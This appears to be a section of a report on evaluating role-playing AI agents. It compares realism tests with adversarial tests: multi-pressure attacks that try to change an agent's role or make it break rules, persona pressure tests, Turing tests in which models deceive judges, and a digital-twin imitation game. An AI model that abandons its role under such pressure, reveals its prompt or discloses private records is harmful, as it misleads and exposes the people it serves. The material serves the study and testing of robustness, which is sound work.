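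In the full test, the hostile user could draw on six kinds of pressure. It could try to change the agent's role, push it to break its rules, lead it into contradictions, confuse it, challenge its authority or play on its emotions. In the baseline, it only tried to change the agent's role. The researchers combined four measures, each from 0 to 1:

overall score = 0.3 × role fidelity + 0.2 × (1 − drift) + 0.3 × (1 − rule violations) + 0.2 × consistency

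| Agent | One kind of pressure | Six kinds of pressure | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 0.867 | 0.693 | 0.174 |
| Financial adviser | 0.850 | 0.661 | 0.189 |
| Health assistant | 0.837 | 0.634 | 0.203 |

The health assistant's violation score rose from 0.094 to 0.287, or from about two violations in ten replies to about six by the researchers' formula. The assistant did somewhat better on two other models, with overall scores of 0.681 on GPT-4o mini and 0.712 on Claude 3.5 Haiku. All three models are now old.

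These results show that testing with one kind of pressure can make an agent look more robust than it is. The study did not measure how much worse the agents behave under attack than in ordinary use, because it included no ordinary conversations and even its baseline was an attack. It also did not test how well human call-centre workers would score against the same hostile user.

Violations were rare in the first three turns and became much more frequent after the sixth. Shouqi and colleagues attribute this to sustained pressure. However, their software favoured the easier kinds of pressure in the first three turns and made the harder ones available later, so the increase could be due to the harder kinds rather than to accumulated pressure. Using the harder kinds from the first turn would help distinguish the two explanations.

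The scoring may also penalise realistic behaviour. Software looked for phrases that suggest an agent is abandoning its role, and its list included "to be honest", which people often say. Each change of tone also lowered the consistency score by 0.1, and these changes accounted for most of the fall in that score. The agents often switched between a formal and a sympathetic manner when the user put emotional pressure on them, as a considerate person might. Three experts' ratings of 60 turns correlated well with the automatic scores (0.75 to 0.82), but the experts used the same scoring rules, so their agreement does not show that the rules suit a human role.

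### Deep Persona's pressure tests

Dror and colleagues designed pressure tests specifically for characters meant to resemble people. To pass, an agent has to react as its character would, so a standard safety refusal counts as a failure even if it is harmless.

| Pressure | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| The tester mentions a shared memory that never happened | The character denies it | The character confirms it, or says that it is an AI |
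| The tester asks for something outside the character's role | The character refuses in its own way | The agent complies, or refuses as an assistant would |
| The tester is aggressive or swears | The character reacts according to its psychology, for example by withdrawing or fighting back | The agent gives a standard safety response |

The researchers give examples of their two teenage characters staying in role under pressure, but they report no pass rate, so it is unclear how often the characters do so. When a clinician asked Sarah directly about suicidal thoughts, she challenged the question and looked straight at him for the first time. When he switched from Hebrew to English, she showed brief confusion, then continued in English. Evelyn met her parent's sarcasm with her own and went back to her phone.

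The pass criteria also need to fit the person. A request for a cake recipe is outside Joan's role as a volunteer, but a real librarian might happily fetch a cookery book or recite her own recipe. A polite person may go along with a memory she doesn't share, particularly if the other person seems sure of it. If 20% of real librarians did this, an agent that denied every false memory would pass the test, but its denial rate would be 20 percentage points higher than theirs.

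### When robustness and realism part ways

An agent that never gives in to pressure may be robust but behave unlike any person. Suppose an evaluator has a library user repeatedly ask Joan to waive a fine, then repeats the scene with real library volunteers in Joan's place. The table gives invented results for the volunteers and three agents.

| | Waives the fine | Stops acting as a librarian |
|---|---|---|
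| Real volunteers | 35% | 0% |
| Agent A | 0% | 0% |
| Agent B | 33% | 0% |
| Agent C | 34% | 12% |

Agent A is the most robust because it never concedes anything to the reader, but it is also the least realistic about fines. Agents B and C both give way on fines about as often as the human volunteers do, but C sometimes drops its role altogether, which a real volunteer cannot do. An evaluator who counted every concession as a failure would rank Agent A first and might not notice the difference between B and C.

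The evaluator has to separate lapses that people also have under pressure, such as being persuaded, losing their tempers or misremembering, from failures specific to software, such as reciting the prompt or adopting the other speaker's identity. The target is the human rate for the lapses and zero for the software failures.

The target behaviour can change when an agent's actions have real consequences. Librarians are supposed to keep quiet about what people borrow, but some gossip. In a simulated town, a librarian agent that gossips as often as human librarians do is realistic and harms nobody. If the same agent answers enquiries for a real library and has access to real records, the acceptable rate is zero, regardless of how often human librarians gossip.

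### Pressure with a human comparison

Some tests that apply pressure still measure realism. Kim and colleagues, for example, put people through the same chained interrogation as the agents, so their results show how closely an agent resembles a person under interrogation.

Without human participants, a similar procedure measures only robustness, as does Zhao and Zhao's separate score for resisting false claims about an agent's identity.

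Hardship inside a simulation also differs from adversarial pressure. The scarce water in *MICROVERSE* puts agents under severe strain, but the same rules apply to all of them and do not change to target their weaknesses. An agent that steals water when it is dying of thirst has not necessarily failed, since a person might steal too. The scenario would become adversarial if a tester adjusted the water supply after every run to find the point at which a particular agent abandoned its principles.

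### Turing tests

A Turing test is adversarial in purpose, because the judge tries to expose the machine. But researchers usually report an average over many judges, most of whom have no special skill at the task, so the result lies between the machine's typical behaviour and its worst case.

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), judges picked GPT-4.5 over a real person as the human 73% of the time. Each judge chatted with a person and an AI system at once, on a split screen, for up to five minutes. The 284 participants, who were psychology students and paid online workers, played 1,023 games. Some models received only minimal instructions and background information. Others were also given the persona of a young, introverted person who uses slang and knows internet culture.

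Brunet provides a way to interpret the results. His measure is highest when judges do no better or worse than guessing:

indistinguishability = 1 − |2 × judges' accuracy − 1|

If judges choose the machine in 73% of games, their accuracy is 27%, and the measure is 1 − |0.54 − 1| = 0.54. The last column of the table applies the formula to the overall results.

| AI system | Share of games in which judges chose it as the human | Indistinguishability |
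|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 56% | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 38% | 0.76 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 0.72 |
| ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s | 23% | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 0.42 |

GPT-4.5 with a persona was the best at deceiving judges, but it was not the hardest to tell apart from people. If a model matched people exactly, judges would choose it as the human half the time. They chose GPT-4.5 much more often than that, so they were consistently reacting to it differently than to real people, even though they drew the wrong conclusion. It was more believable than real people because it was closer to the judges' idea of a person, but that did not make it more realistic.

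The persona made a large difference, and the researchers had chosen it because it worked best in an exploratory comparison of five prompts and seven models. The 73% therefore describes a character selected for its success at this game. It does not show how often people would accept GPT-4.5 as Joan, and people who did accept it could not tell whether it resembled a particular librarian.

The test also put less pressure on the models than its purpose suggests. In 61% of games, judges made small talk. They were most accurate when they said something strange or used a known trick for overriding a model's instructions, but few did so. Jones and Bergen caution that the judges who used these approaches may have been better at the task anyway. If all judges used the most effective approach, the same models might get quite different results, which would better show how they perform in the worst case.

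The choice of judges mattered too. Llama with a persona won 65% of its games against online workers but only 45% against students. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* suggests that the students and the people they judged could use their shared knowledge of the campus. According to the university, models also passed in a 15-minute version, in which the researchers replaced GPT-4.5 with GPT-5. This makes the five-minute limit a less likely explanation for the result, but 15 minutes is still far too short to test whether an agent keeps an identity for weeks.

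An earlier experiment shows why even a simple pass mark needs a human baseline. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), each judge talked to one partner and decided whether it was human. Judges accepted GPT-4 as human 54% of the time and real people 67% of the time. GPT-4 therefore scored 13 percentage points below the human baseline, a much smaller gap than the 46 points between its score and 100%.

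Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) extended these tests to other abilities in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*. They ran 72,191 tests with 37 AI systems across six tasks, including conversation, word association and estimating colours. An agent can do well at one task and poorly at another, so passing the conversation task does not show that it is humanlike in general.

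Models are much worse judges than people in these tests. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), which used spoken dialogue, people identified the type of speaker correctly 73% of the time, compared with an average of 45% for nine models. Several of the models labelled almost everything as human. Agarwal (2026), in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*, reports on another study in which seven chatbots acting as judges identified only three AI participants in 98 tests. An agent may therefore pass a test judged by a model only because that model rarely labels any participant as a machine.

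### Judges who know the person

A digital twin faces a harder test when the judge knows the person it represents. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a test, the Personal Imitation Game. A judge chats for up to ten minutes with two partners, one of whom is supposed to be a particular friend while the other imitates that friend. They discuss a set problem, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and the rules forbid unrelated personal questions that would immediately reveal which partner is the friend.

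The researchers first tried the game with ten groups of three friends. The judges identified the right person in 17 of 30 rounds, which is not significantly better than guessing. Knowing someone well does not make the task easy, at least when the impostor knows them too.

They then built an AI version of the lead author from a personality test, an autobiography and an archive of 434,085 messages covering more than ten years. It ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model. His friends took part without knowing that an AI was involved.

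| Judge's choice | Result |
|---|---|
| AI version or a friend imitating the author | Chose the AI in 7 of 10 rounds |
| AI version or the author himself | Chose the author in 13 of 20 rounds |

Neither result differs significantly from chance, but this does not show that the AI was indistinguishable from the author. With only 20 rounds, the judges' true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 82%. The author was also answering two chats at once, which may have made him seem less like himself.

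In interviews afterwards, friends said the AI exaggerated the author's habits, using too many emojis and the same greeting three times. One friend had called the AI incompetent and become suspicious when it did not respond, because the real author would have pushed back. Staying calm when insulted would count in an agent's favour in many robustness tests, but here it helped reveal that the agent was an AI. Its instructions to stay on topic may have discouraged it from arguing.

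Wellyanto and colleagues describe their test as adversarial and argue that an agent that passes it would probably pass more easily in everyday use, when nobody is looking for an impostor. This is reasonable if passing means avoiding detection, but it is less convincing for behavioural realism in general, because a ten-minute conversation about an elephant does not show whether the agent would keep the author's promises, make his decisions or change its mind when he would.

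### Arguments over the two kinds of test

Realism tests are the right evidence for claims about what usually happens. If a council wants to know how residents will react to a notice, it doesn't help to learn that an expert can make a simulated resident recite its instructions. Adversarial results can even mislead the council if it treats the failures as typical and chooses a stubborn agent over a realistic one.

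The main weakness of realism tests is that averages hide failures that are rare per turn but frequent across a large service. An agent that fails once in 100,000 turns would pass almost any realism test, but it would fail about ten times a day in a companion service with a million daily turns. A message that nobody would have sent by chance can also become common after someone posts it online, which makes the evaluator's sample of ordinary situations out of date.

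A determined tester can make almost any agent fail, so a failure alone is weak evidence. Giving testers a fixed budget partly solves this problem. If two versions of Joan face the same testers, with the same information and number of attempts, an evaluator can compare how many attempts each version withstands. The comparison still depends on the testers' skill, and practising on one version may make them better at attacking that version, so they should switch between versions in random order.

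Another objection is that adversarial tests encourage developers to build rigid characters. A developer could stop Joan from being talked out of her identity by training her to reject everything a visitor says, but she would then also reject the surveyor's report that ought to change her mind about the library. The solution is to define failure narrowly. Joan should fail if she accepts a new name and life history because a visitor insists, since a real librarian would not do that, but she should not fail just for changing her opinion.

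Comparisons with humans under pressure also have limits. Researchers cannot reasonably subject volunteers to hours of abuse, and volunteers who know they are in a study may be more patient than they would be at work. Records of real complaints can supply part of the comparison if the people involved agree to their use. Evaluators don't need a human score for failures that only software can have, such as revealing a prompt.

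### Choosing and combining the tests

A claim about how an agent usually behaves needs a realism test. The agent also needs an adversarial test if a single failure could do serious harm or if users could gain by causing one. The table applies these criteria to some common uses.

| Use | Realism test | Adversarial test |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated town | Essential, for the population as well as the individuals | Usually a low priority, because nobody is trying to break the agents |
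| Simulated customer for testing an assistant | Essential | Needed if developers also train the assistant on it, because training can find and exploit the simulator's weaknesses |
| Simulated patient for training clinicians | Essential | Useful, because trainees will try unexpected things |
| Public companion with an invented character | Needed for fidelity to the character's design | Essential, because users may be vulnerable and some will look for failures |

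An evaluator who needs to measure both realism and robustness should keep the scores separate, because a lifelike agent that fails easily under adversarial pressure could get the same average score as a robust agent that behaves unlike any person.

For Joan, the evaluator could proceed in this order:

1. Run the realism test on ordinary encounters, including rude and persistent visitors in their usual proportions.
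2. Test a larger number of difficult encounters and compare Joan's rates of giving way, losing her temper and misremembering with those of real volunteers. Report these results separately, because they no longer reflect the usual mix.
3. List the failures that would be unacceptable at any rate, such as abandoning her identity or disclosing a real borrower's record.
4. Give several skilled testers a fixed number of attempts to cause those failures, and record how many attempts each failure took.
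5. Correct the weaknesses and repeat the search with new testers, since the first group's methods may no longer work even if others do.
6. Run the realism test again, because a Joan who can no longer be tricked may also have stopped listening to her neighbours.
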